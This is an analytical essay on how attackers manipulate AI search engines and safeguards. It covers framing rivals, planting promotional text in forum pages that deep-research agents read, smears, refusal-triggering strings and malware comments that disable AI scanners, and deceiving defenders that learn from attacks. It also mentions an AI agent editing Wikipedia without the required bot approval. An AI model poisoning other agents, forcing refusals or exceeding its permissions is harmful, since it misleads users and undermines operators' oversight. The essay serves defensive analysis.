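$$x_i^* = \sum_s (\pi_i^s - \pi_0^s)\, r_i^s,$$

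and $i$ attacks when the attack is worth more than that.

Baliga and colleagues prove that in this model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before. Suppose two sellers, Alder and Birch, manipulate a forum equally often, there are no false alarms, and the manipulative text gives no clue to which of them wrote it. When the operator detects manipulation, it thinks Alder is guilty with probability 50%. If Birch triples its attempts, that probability falls to 25%. An operator that requires 40% certainty before acting now leaves Alder alone, so Alder manipulates more. Similarly, an operator that blamed one notorious spammer for everything would let all the others manipulate unpunished.

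Suspicion depends on how often each attacker attacks compared with the others, so if all of them double their attempts, none looks less guilty. Attacks therefore don't escalate without limit, and the model has only one equilibrium.

### Better evidence can weaken deterrence

Better evidence often helps a defender deter more attacks. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does catching more attacks whose authors are clear. But it can also help to stop noticing attacks that the defender can't attribute to their real authors with enough confidence to punish anyone, because traces of these attacks only make the evidence against other attackers less convincing.

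In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and punishes only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. An Israeli attack leaves Israeli-looking traces two thirds of the time and otherwise goes unnoticed. A Saudi attack leaves Israeli-looking traces, Saudi-looking traces or no traces, each a third of the time. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Israel is then 76% likely to be guilty when the traces look Israeli, and Saudi-looking traces prove Saudi guilt, so Iran punishes in both cases.

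Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Iran can no longer tell who is behind a Saudi-looking attack, so it stops punishing anyone for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Its extra attacks make Israeli-looking traces unreliable too, and Iran stops punishing altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before. A search engine could make the same mistake by using a more sensitive detector that finds much more planted text on forums but doesn't help identify who wrote it.

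Another example involves only one attacker. The United States recognizes North Korean attacks by the servers they come from. This server evidence appears after three quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea uses 25% of its opportunities to attack. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. Finding the code proves that North Korea attacked, but not finding it makes them doubt the server evidence, so the United States punishes less often when it has only that evidence. North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%. This happens only if North Korea knows about the new evidence and the United States can't commit to its response in advance.

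### Who makes a good scapegoat

Baliga and colleagues also model an attacker that can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it more often imitates those who are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy, because evidence pointing to them is convincing. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea already had a reputation for such attacks.

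The imitator in the model wants to escape blame and doesn't care what happens to the party it imitates. A framer wants that party penalized, but needs the same kind of false evidence. The best target is probably a seller with a history of spamming in a recognizable style. Even a seller who has stopped spamming is easy to frame if the operator treats past violations as evidence of guilt.

### A policy set in advance

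As in the inspection example, the defender does better if it can commit to a policy, because it can then consider the attacks the policy will prevent as well as the risk of punishing an innocent party. Baliga and colleagues prove that, compared with the case without commitment, each attacker attacks no more often, and the defender punishes each attacker at least as often after at least one signal.

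Commitment makes the best policy tougher after a strong signal but more lenient after a weak one. In the paper's example, a weak signal is equally likely with or without an attack, while a strong signal is three times as likely after one. Without commitment, the defender punishes half the time after either signal. The best committed policy punishes 75% of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Punishing after the weak signal doesn't deter attacks, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely. The 75% chance of punishment after the strong signal is just enough to deter an attacker who would gain a quarter as much from attacking as they would lose from being punished.

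For a search engine, manipulative text on Alder's own product page is fairly strong evidence against Alder, though someone may have hacked the page. The same text in a comment on an open forum is weak evidence, because anyone can post there. An operator following the model would commit to penalizing sellers for manipulative text on their own pages and give little weight to such text in forum comments. It would also reserve extra punishment for the manipulators most likely to change their minds, who aren't necessarily the worst offenders.

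The main model has no place for framing, however, because attackers gain nothing when the defender punishes somebody else. Suppose we add this, so that attacker $i$ gains $k$ whenever the defender punishes its rival $j$. The cutoff becomes

$$x_i^* = \sum_s (\pi_i^s - \pi_0^s)\,(r_i^s - k\,r_j^s).$$

If $i$'s attacks mostly get $j$ punished, this number can be negative, in which case $i$ will attack even if the attack itself is worth nothing.

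Some of the paper's conclusions can reverse when attackers profit from each other's punishment. In the original model, making the defender more punitive or giving it a harsher response always strengthens deterrence. Giving it a milder response can weaken deterrence, because the defender is tempted to use it when in doubt. When attackers can profit from a rival's punishment, a harsher response also increases the reward for framing, and a milder one, such as discounting, can remove that reward.

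### Google's experience with links

Search engines faced framing long before they wrote answers. Google treats a link to a page as a sign that the page is worth reading, so spammers buy and fabricate links. In April 2012, Google announced a change, later known as Penguin, that lowered the rankings of sites with unusual linking patterns, among others. But site owners don't control who links to them, so if bad links can hurt a site, a competitor can create them to lower its ranking. Search marketers call this negative SEO (search engine optimization).

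Six months later, Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) announced a way for site owners to respond. Google told them to first get as many bad links as possible removed from the web, then upload a list of the rest for it to ignore. It intended the tool mainly for sites that had received a warning about unnatural links. According to The Next Web's *Google’s Disavow Links tool lets site masters ask to exclude low-quality links* (2012), the tool's description addressed owners who believed their ranking was "being harmed by low-quality links you do not control". Google thus at least allowed that other people's links could do harm.

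Some of the dozens of readers who commented under the announcement said they had been victims. One wrote that somebody had pointed 1,000 spammy links at four pages of a site they managed, and that its daily visitors fell from 80,000 to 40,000 when Penguin arrived. The commenter estimated that an automated system could place such links in five minutes. Nobody verified these stories, and the timing proves little because Penguin changed the rankings of many sites at once. Another commenter admitted taking six months to realize that the company's own link building was the problem.

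Other readers worried that the tool would help spammers, who could now build links freely and disavow the ones that got them into trouble. In the framing example, the tool reduces the penalty for both guilty and innocent sites, so it helps only if innocent sites benefit more. They may well benefit less, because a company that bought its links has a list of them, while a framed company has to pick out the harmful ones from all the links to its site.

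In September 2016, Illyes announced in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) that Google's Penguin would devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site, and that it would update continuously. Until then, Google had refreshed the list of affected sites only periodically, so an owner who had cleaned up a site had to wait for the next refresh to recover.

Gary Illyes, who worked on Google's ranking team, distinguished demoting from devaluing in an exchange reported by Search Engine Roundtable. Demoting a site meant adjusting its rank, while devaluing meant making sure that the junk links pointing at it had no effect. In the terms used here, Google replaced an automatic penalty with automatic discounting. A site could still fall if spammy links had raised its rank, but only to where it would have been without them. Illyes added that Google's reviewers might still take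 harsher manual action against anyone systematically trying to spam. This arrangement resembles the best committed policy in the model, which penalizes only where the evidence is strong, provided that human reviewers are better at telling who is responsible.

It is unclear how often sabotage had worked. In October 2016, Illyes asked for examples of sites that negative SEO had hurt and said that none had turned up, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Concerned With Negative SEO With New Penguin 4.0* (2016). Google could see far more of the links and rankings than any site owner, but it usually couldn't see who had paid for a link, so a successful framing looked just like a deserved penalty in its records. Site owners had an obvious motive to blame a competitor. The 2016 change doesn't settle the dispute either, because Google presented it as something site owners had often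 asked for and didn't say that sabotage was the reason.

### Fake praise and fake sales for competitors

Online marketplaces provide clearer evidence, since the motive is the same and a platform's penalty can cost a shop most of its income. The Lowdown Blog's *Self-Dealing In the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace* (2019) reproduces part of an investigation into Amazon sellers. As Amazon cracked down on fake reviews, sellers found it more effective to buy them for competitors than for themselves. Someone did this to a seller named Plansky, whose product received a burst of fake five-star reviews. Stine, who advises sellers in trouble with Amazon, had seen the scheme before and called it a "dirty seller trick".

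Another part of the same investigation, published by Longreads, found that sellers repeatedly used Amazon's enforcement campaigns against each other. After some hoverboards exploded in 2016 and Amazon became stricter about safety, sellers bought rival products, set them on fire and posted the photographs in reviews. Others misused a program that lets trademark owners take down listings they accuse of infringement. These accounts show that framing and similar tactics happen on Amazon, but not how common they are or how often they fool Amazon.

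A Chinese criminal case is firmer evidence, because a court examined what happened. Huanqiu's *对首例淘宝刷单入刑案的解释学浅探*, a legal commentary, describes how a shop owner on Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, hired people to place orders with a competitor and return the goods almost immediately. Taobao concluded that the competitor was faking its own sales and demoted it in search results, which cost it more than 100,000 yuan. The fake orders would normally have made the competitor look popular, so this was also framing, but it used orders instead of text.

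The court convicted the owner of sabotaging production and business operations. The statute covers sabotage by destroying machinery, injuring draft animals or "other methods". According to the commentary, the court stretched the statute too far by applying it to fake orders. News reports described the conviction as the first of its kind in China.

Sellers can also get a rival penalized without planting anything, by filing false complaints. Rouse's *First Unfair Competition Case Ruled by Hangzhou Internet Court* reports a 2019 judgment against a Taobao seller who had used forged authorization papers and trademark certificates to file complaints against a competing sportswear shop. The court ordered the seller to pay 2.1 million yuan in damages. Like planted manipulation, the forged documents exploited the platform's reliance on evidence that a competitor could fabricate.

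Courts can deter framing if investigators can identify the framers. In the numerical example, framing earns 1.4 at a penalty of 9. It would stop being profitable if about one in five successful framers had to repay the victim's whole loss. That rate may be realistic on a marketplace that requires an account and a payment for every order, because investigators can follow those records, whereas an anonymous forum comment leaves much less evidence.

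### Who wrote the comment?

AI search engines draw on many pages that outsiders can write on. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and combine the results into a long report. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, and 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. Among the commercial agents they examined, such sites accounted for 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research.

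For almost every topic, each open-source agent also retrieved at least one user-written page for several different questions, so a manipulator doesn't have to guess how people will phrase them. To test how an attacker could exploit this, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the snippet from one popular page, without changing the live web. The altered snippet reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current one might be harder to fool.

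In one test, a Reddit comment recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin, and an agent then recommended it, citing the Reddit page. Suppose the restaurant were real and an operator found the comment. The owner might have written it, or a marketing agency, an enthusiastic customer, or a competitor hoping to get the restaurant penalized, and the words would be the same in each case. Reddit could check which account posted the comment and what else it had posted, but a search engine reading the page would have much less evidence of who wrote it. A rule that blames whoever the text favors would catch an owner who planted the comment, but it would also punish an owner for a comment planted by a competitor.

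Zhang and colleagues tested promotion, not framing, but their work on defenses is relevant to both. Methods that look for unnatural wording did poorly because the planted text was more fluent than typical forum posts. The best method scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were simple methods based on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a stronger detector might do better.

When a detector often misses subtle promotion, the operator needs a larger penalty to deter it, and the larger penalty makes framing a rival more attractive. If the detector in the numerical example caught only a fifth of ordinary manipulation, the penalty would have to be 37.5. Blatant text planted to frame a rival would still be easy to catch, so framing would earn 7.9, almost as much as a successful manipulation.

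An operator could avoid the problem by ignoring all user-written pages. When the researchers blocked these pages for one agent, an automated grader's average rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the grader is not very sensitive to the loss of sources, and that blocking discards real expertise along with planted text. For someone choosing a coffee grinder, a forum where people describe how theirs broke may be the best source. If the operator can separate the suspicious comment from the rest of the thread, discounting only that comment would preserve most of the expertise.

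After a draft of the paper became public, the moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that manipulators were already targeting the community, and they changed how they moderate. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements, and about 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Google has extended its spam policies to AI answers, and Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, says the study shows why enforcing them at the source is difficult. A search engine has to decide whom to blame before it can impose a penalty, while moderators can delete a planted comment without knowing who wrote it.

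### Lies about a competitor

Birch could also harm Alder more directly by publishing false claims that Alder's grinders catch fire. Reboot, an agency that sells services for improving how brands appear in AI answers, tested this kind of attack on an invented person, "Fred Brazeal". Sissons's *Negative GEO experiment* describes how the agency published a damaging profile of Brazeal, including allegations of unethical marketing and legal action, on a few established websites. The agency then asked 11 AI models the same questions about him several times a day.

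After several weeks, two systems were citing the sites. Perplexity repeated the allegations with phrases such as "is reported as". ChatGPT mentioned them but questioned the sources and noted that no reliable outlet supported the claims. The other nine models never mentioned the test content, even months later. The test involved one fictional person with no other online presence, so it is weak evidence about a real company, whose reviews and press coverage would compete with the lies.

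Such a smear works when the AI system believes the text, while framing works when the system recognizes the text as manipulative and penalizes the wrong party. Skepticism like ChatGPT's protects Alder from a smear, but a framer can exploit it if it leads to a penalty.

Discounting protects Alder from both fake praise and smears, as long as the detector catches the text. Sellers can exploit penalties with either. If the operator punished whichever seller seemed to benefit from a false claim about Alder, Alder could publish an obvious lie about its own grinder to get Birch penalized.

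## Setting off a refusal to stop an AI system

Framing works only if the operator blames the wrong party. An attacker who only wants an AI system to stop working doesn't care who is blamed, and can plant text that makes the system refuse, so that its own defense makes it unavailable. In computer security, making a service unavailable is called denial of service.

In the two-seller market, a refusal cut each seller from 50 sales to 30, so neither had a reason to cause one. But suppose Alder's grinder is much better, and an honest answer would send 80 shoppers to Alder and 20 to Birch. If the engine refuses to answer, each gets 30, so Birch gains 10 sales by causing a refusal.

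### A test string that worked for anyone

Companies that build products on Anthropic's Claude models can stream replies, receiving the text piece by piece as the model writes it. If a classifier detects a violation of Anthropic's policies while a reply is streaming, the reply stops with a "refusal" code and no message for the user. Developers must make sure their products can handle this, but provoking a real refusal means writing a request that breaks the rules. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore gave them a fixed string of text that triggered a refusal on demand. Antivirus software has a similar harmless test file.

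The string worked in any text that reached the model, no matter who wrote it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put the string, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. It didn't require Claude to follow an instruction, so teaching Claude to ignore instructions in web pages probably wouldn't have stopped the attack.

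One copy of the string could halt a session repeatedly. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an application usually resends the earlier conversation with each new request. Once a page containing the string entered the conversation, every later request contained it too. Anthropic warned developers that refusals would continue until they removed or changed the part that had caused the first refusal.

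Frichette considers this a risk in how developers use Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude itself, because developers could have filtered out the string. But Anthropic could have made filtering unnecessary by letting developers request a test refusal through a setting that a web page can't change.

### Who used the string

The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of a personal site to cut down on spam written by language models. When Aphyr asked Claude about a page, the chat paused. In Aphyr's tests, the trick worked only when the page marked the string as computer code, and Claude often read an older stored copy of a page instead of the new one. Aphyr didn't report whether the spam decreased.

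Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent in March 2026. The agent ran on Claude and wrote articles under the name TomWikiAssist, without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. After editors noticed, one of them posted the string on the account's talk page, where users leave each other messages. According to *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's blog, every scheduled session then ended as soon as the agent fetched that page.

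Finding the cause took twelve hours, because a session that ended this way looked like one that had timed out or hit a bug. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested the agent had done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its goals didn't help, probably because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs. The operator finally cleared that context and added code that replaces the string before the model reads it.

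Another post on the blog, TomWikiAssist's *The Interrogation* (2026), mentions two attempts and says the string has no effect. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reconciles the accounts by reporting that the string worked the first time and failed the second. An editor found in the code's public history that the operator had changed the code between the attempts.

Many people would sympathize with Aphyr and the editors, who were trying to keep out an unwelcome machine. But anyone could use the same string to disable a competitor's customer service. Frichette also lists malware among the string's known uses but gives no details. The malware that security companies have described more fully relied on other text.

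By May 2026, Anthropic had disabled the string, according to Frichette, and it no longer appeared on *Streaming refusals*, the Anthropic documentation page that had included it.

### Causing refusals with ordinary text

Disabling the string removed the most reliable trigger, but text on a forbidden subject can still cause a refusal. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies how an attacker could cause a refusal with text that doesn't look dangerous. In the paper's main tests, the attacker can insert a short text into another person's requests, for example by tampering with the template that an app wraps around each question.

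To find such texts, the researchers started with an openly unsafe request. A program repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it, keeping versions that were shorter and less obviously unsafe but still caused refusals. The researchers tested Llama Guard, Meta's series of separate classifiers for screening conversations, and several chat models with built-in safety training. The table shows how many harmless requests the inserted text blocked.

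| Safeguard and what the attacker can do | Text at the end of the request | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, attacker can inspect the model | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, attacker can only query it | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, attacker can only query it | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, attacker can only query it | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 caused its predecessor to block 66% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block under 1%. The researchers say GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons. This is doubtful because, unlike later reasoning models, GPT-4o doesn't work through a problem before answering. They also tried two existing defenses on the open safeguards. Both weakened the attack, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

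These models are now old, and the setup differs from web search, where someone who plants text on a page can't choose where it ends up in the model's input. The attack was less effective at random positions and in long requests. The researchers also caused refusals by tampering with a model's training data, which is a slower way to cause false alarms.

Malware authors have since taken the cruder approach of adding code comments with material that AI models are supposed to refuse. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text matters only to a reader, such as an AI scanner that checks software packages for malware. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious packages that steal programmers' passwords and access keys. The harmful file opens with a long comment that contains such material along with fake system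 instructions. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script has a comment requesting help to build a nuclear weapon. Neither company shows that the text stopped a scanner in a real attack.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) tested whether text planted in malware could stop an AI model from analyzing it by setting off a refusal. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave several models one file from a wave of such malware. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's filter blocked it when a program sent the request, but not in the Gemini chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malware.

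Cohen saw models begin to point out the suspicious code before the filter replaced their replies with a refusal, so the blocked models weren't worse at recognizing malware. A test with one file can't establish how often scanners fail, and vendors may have changed their filters since June 2026, but the test shows that newer models can still be stopped this way.

### When forcing a refusal pays

Let $L$ be what a refusal costs users, $b$ the share of that loss that the attacker gains, $q$ the probability that the planted text causes a refusal, and $c$ the cost of placing it. Planting the text pays when

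$$bLq > c.$$

Suppose losing the grinder comparison harms shoppers by the equivalent of 100 sales a day. Birch gains 10 sales a day, so $b$ is 0.1. If the text has an 80% chance of working and costs the equivalent of 2 sales to place, Birch gains an average of 8 sales on the first day, for a profit of 6. If a successful attack lasts ten days before anyone finds the text, the average gain is 80 sales for the same cost.

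The test string was close to ideal for an attacker because it worked almost every time and took no effort to copy. Anyone who gained even slightly from stopping Claude had reason to use it. A comment about weapons is less reliable, since its effect depends on which model reads it, but adding one to malware also takes almost no effort. Operators can't do much about $c$, so they have to make refusals less likely or less rewarding for attackers.

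Making refusals less likely has a drawback if it weakens safeguards for everyone. A vendor can instead relax safeguards for people with a good reason to handle dangerous material. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes special access for approved security professionals, and notes that the filters may still block some permitted work. This access is for cybersecurity, so it may not help when the planted text is about nuclear weapons.

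### Stopping less of the system

The other approach is to reduce $L$. Suppose the engine compares the grinders using 20 pages, and one page contains the planted text. The engine could stop altogether, set that page aside until a person has checked it, or remove only the planted text. The losses in the table are invented, and $b$ stays at 0.1 for simplicity.

| Response | Users' loss | Attacker's average gain | Attacker's profit after paying 2 |
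|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole session | 100 | 8 | 6 |
| Hold the page for a person and continue | 5 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Drop the passage and continue | 1 | 0.08 | −1.92 |

Any response that causes users a loss of less than 25 makes this attack unprofitable. If a program can post the text for 0.1 a page, forcing reviews becomes profitable again, but getting passages dropped remains unprofitable.

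The engine can easily drop a passage when the trigger is a fixed string. When the trigger is ordinary text, the engine first has to find the passage, and Cohen points out that a safety filter evaluates the whole input at once. The operator can split the page and test the parts separately. Repeated halving finds a single offending passage among 20 in at most five tests, but an attacker can plant several.

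The main risk of continuing is that the page contains other manipulation the detector missed. An attacker could even plant an obvious decoy so that the engine removes it and treats the rest of the page as safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a second manipulative passage, which would tilt the comparison and cause shoppers a loss of 20. Dropping only the first passage then has an average loss of 7, made up of 1 for the passage itself and 6 for the possible second one. Dropping the whole page removes both for a loss of 5, so it is the better choice here. Stopping the session would be far worse, with a loss of 100.

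Stopping makes more sense when the system can do serious damage. If an assistant has access to a company's email and the second passage could make it leak customer records, a loss of 1,000, then continuing means an average loss of about 300, while stopping means a loss of 100. But an operator that always stops the assistant will attract more people who want it stopped. The operator could instead restart the assistant from a point before it read the page and let it keep working without the ability to send email.

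### What a refusal should mean

An attacker writes the material that a malware scanner examines, and what the attacker gains from a refusal depends on what happens to the file afterward. If the company's software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", which can happen by accident, the malware gets through. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that watches only for errors will miss it. Refusals now come with a category and an explanation, which should make an incident like the one on Wikipedia quicker to diagnose.

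Automatically rejecting every file that causes a refusal stops the malware but gives attackers another way to cause harm. They could slip alarming text into a harmless package that many companies need, and the companies' scanners would all reject it. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, recommends recording the result as "assessment incomplete" and retrying without a language model or by another method. Olejnik also advises processing items separately so that one refusal can't halt a whole batch.

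The alternative check has to work on a file containing the same text. Anthropic suggests retrying on another Claude model, but every Claude setup in Cohen's test refused the file. Older methods that search code for suspicious patterns don't refuse files, and Socket notes that they still work on this malware. They should examine the original file, not a cleaned-up copy, because ESET warns that attackers could disguise malicious code as confidential information. A scanner that deleted such passages would delete the malicious code before checking it.

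A person can settle the remaining cases if there aren't too many. Suppose a reviewer can handle 50 cases a day and normally gets 10. An attacker who adds 90 a day, at a cost of 0.1 each, spends 9 a day and makes the backlog grow by 50 a day. Genuine cases then wait longer, and ESET warns that attackers may force human review to exploit this delay. The operator can limit the backlog by grouping identical texts so that the reviewer decides about them once, but an attacker can use a language model to write a different text for each case cheaply. The operator therefore also needs a rule for what happens to a page or file while it waits for review.

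## Misleading a defender that learns from attacks

In most of the examples so far, the operator's policy stayed fixed. Real operators revise their policies as they see new attacks, which helps them correct bad guesses about what manipulators want. But a manipulator who knows the operator is learning can stage attacks to mislead the operator.

### Pretending to want something else

In the earlier game with one reviewer, the operator lost 6 from manipulation of pages about expensive products (type A) and 3 from manipulation of pages about cheap ones (type B), and the manipulator gained the same amounts. Now suppose the manipulator is Alder, which sells mostly cheap grinders and gains 2 from type A but 6 from type B.

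If the operator knows this and guards A with probability $p$, Alder averages $2(1-p)$ by attacking A and $6p$ by attacking B. These are equal at $p = 1/4$. The operator prefers an attack on B, which does less damage, so it guards A a quarter of the time, or slightly more to break the tie, and B the rest of the time.

An operator that doesn't know Alder's gains can try different odds and watch which pages Alder attacks. When the reviewer splits their time evenly, Alder's honest choice is B, where Alder gains 3 on average, compared with 1 on A. But Alder can attack A instead, and keep choosing whatever a manipulator with gains of 6 and 3 would choose. The operator then concludes that it faces the zero-sum opponent of the original game and guards A two thirds of the time.

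| | Alder behaves honestly | Alder feigns gains of 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the operator guards A | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| What Alder attacks in the end | B | B |
| Alder's average gain | 1.5 | 4 |
| Operator's average loss | 0.75 | 2 |

Attacking B doesn't expose Alder, because at these odds a manipulator with gains of 6 and 3 would find both types equally attractive. Gan, Xu and colleagues call this imitative deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019). The attacker consistently behaves as if it had someone else's payoffs, so the defender commits to a policy designed for an attacker with those payoffs.

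Alder loses something at first by pretending. It gives up 2 each time it attacks A while the reviewer splits their time evenly, and at most 3.33 per trial whatever the odds, so it loses no more than about 33 over ten trials. It then gains an extra 2.5 from every attack and makes up the loss within 14 rounds. Research on this kind of deception mostly leaves out the learning phase because it assumes the final policy stays in place for a long time. An operator that restarts learning every few weeks would give Alder less time to profit.

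The example also has only one manipulator. The web has many, so Alder would pay for the staged attacks while everyone else who manipulates pages about cheap products shared the benefit. Alder's attacks might also be too few to change the operator's policy. A large spam network has more reason to stage attacks than a single grinder company.

### Why a zero-sum disguise works so well

No other lie would have given Alder a larger gain. An operator that guards A two thirds of the time loses 2 whichever type Alder attacks, so no lie can persuade it to adopt a policy under which it expects to lose more than 2. If Alder is to attack B, the operator's expected loss of $3p$ must therefore be at most 2, which limits $p$ to 2/3 and Alder's gain of $6p$ to 4. Under the same limit, Alder would gain at most 0.67 by attacking A.

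*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for security games in general. An attacker can always get the best result that deception allows by leading the defender to its maximin policy, which minimizes the defender's worst possible loss. If that policy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, posing as a zero-sum opponent is one of the best lies. It is also easy to believe, since defenders expect attackers to want what hurts them.

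A defender can compute its maximin policy without knowing anything about the attacker, so the deceived defender has learned nothing useful. But it is no worse off than if it had played that policy from the start.

### How far the deception can go

Outside security games, the follower can choose from a wider range of lies, but the same limit applies. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. They also give an efficient method for finding the fake payoffs that produce the follower's favorite outcome.

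One of their examples works like a negotiation. Suppose a platform earns 1 if it charges a seller a fee and the seller stays. The seller earns 1 by staying without a fee, 0 by staying with one, and 0.1 by leaving. The platform should commit to charging the fee 90% of the time, which leaves the seller just willing to stay. But if the seller behaves as though leaving were worth 0.99, the platform will charge the fee only 1% of the time. The seller's average payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the platform's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

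The seller could go further and feign a value of 1, but then the platform would expect to earn nothing under any policy and might pick one the seller doesn't like. Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can avoid this problem in general by giving up an arbitrarily small amount, so that the leader's only best choice is the outcome the follower wants.

Followers in these models know the leader's payoffs. Manipulators usually don't, but their ignorance gives the leader only limited protection. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower can start without knowing the payoffs and learn the best manipulation by feigning different preferences and watching how the leader's commitment changes. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but that could still be a lot for someone who must wait weeks for a search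 engine to react.

Repeating whatever has worked, instead of guessing at the follower's motives, does not help the leader either. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader that sees only its own rewards and uses no-regret learning, a family of methods that do about as well over time as the best single action would have. If the follower sticks to a misleading pattern of responses, the leader gradually learns the best action against that pattern.

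A follower's deception can occasionally benefit the leader too. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a follower pretends to prefer cooperation, which reassures the leader enough that both cooperate. In an example from *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the follower's manipulation partly corrects a bias in the leader's own estimates. Neither case closely resembles that of a spammer facing a search engine.

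### A policy that expects lies

The operator in the grinder example made a mistake by always playing the best response to whatever attacker it seemed to face. It could instead commit in advance to a rule that sets its odds for each apparent attacker, and choose that rule knowing that attackers may lie.

Suppose the operator thinks that manipulators have either Alder's true gains or the zero-sum gains of 6 for A and 3 for B. When the operator seems to face the zero-sum type, it guards A 66% of the time instead of 66.7%. A real zero-sum manipulator then slightly prefers to attack A, where it gains 2.04, over B, where it gains 1.98. To keep up the disguise, Alder must also attack A, but it gains only 0.68 from this and would gain 1.5 by behaving honestly, so it drops the disguise. In exchange, the operator loses 2.04 instead of 2 when it meets a real zero-sum manipulator.

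That tiny change works against only one lie. If Alder could also pass for a manipulator with gains of 5 and 3, an operator who had not prepared for this lie would guard A five eighths of the time, and Alder would attack B and gain 3.75. So the rule has to cover every type that Alder could plausibly imitate.

For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan, Guo and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best such rule. They compare the defender's payoff under a rule with what it would get if attackers were honest, and judge the rule by the type for which the defender keeps the smallest share. Under the best rule, no attacker gains by lying. For long or unknown lists, they suggest a rule that sometimes steers the attacker, based on its apparent type, toward a target the defender would rather not lose. An honest attacker is indifferent between the targets in question,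 but an impostor usually cares a great deal which one it has to attack.

How much a defender gains by accounting for deception depends on which disguises attackers can use. In randomly generated security games, a defender that ignored deception lost very little. When Gan, Guo and colleagues added a zero-sum type to every attacker's list of possible disguises, a defender that ignored deception lost much more, while the best rule kept most of the payoff the defender would get against honest attackers, and sometimes nearly all of it. The second setup is probably closer to content manipulation, since a manipulator can believably pose as someone who wants to do as much damage as possible. Both setups are simulations with made-up payoffs.

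Gan, Xu and colleagues studied Stackelberg games in general, where finding even a near-optimal rule for the leader is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable if the leader may randomize among outcomes and must make honesty every follower's best choice. They illustrate the benefit of planning for deception with rangers who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher whose preferences shift with black-market prices. The rangers would average a payoff of 0.25 against an honest poacher. Against a deceptive one, they average 0 if they take the poacher's behavior at face value and 0.2475 if they plan for deception.

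All of these rules rely on the attacker continuing to act like the type it imitates. In the grinder example, Alder could pose as the zero-sum type until the operator settles on guarding A 66% of the time, then attack B for a payoff of 3.96. The operator would know at once that Alder had lied, but a manipulator who can open a new site next week may not mind. Gan, Xu and colleagues leave attackers who stop pretending for future work.

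### Teaching a filter to block honest traffic

A detector that an operator retrains on examples usually looks for features that are common in flagged text and rare elsewhere, rather than estimating anyone's payoffs. It isn't guaranteed to do at least as well as a cautious policy, and whoever supplies the examples can influence what it blocks.

Computer-security researchers ran into this problem in the 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) were spreading too fast for people to respond. Several groups built systems that searched suspicious network traffic for recurring sequences, called signatures, and blocked any traffic that contained them. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed that the first such systems were very successful against worms whose writers weren't yet trying to fool them.

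*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes how an attacker could turn such a system against the network it protects. The attacker behaves like a worm so that the system flags its traffic as suspicious, then sends copies of an ordinary request, such as one for a company's home page. The system learns to treat that request as a sign of a worm and blocks it for everyone. The attack is compared to an allergy because the harm comes from the defense's reaction to something harmless.

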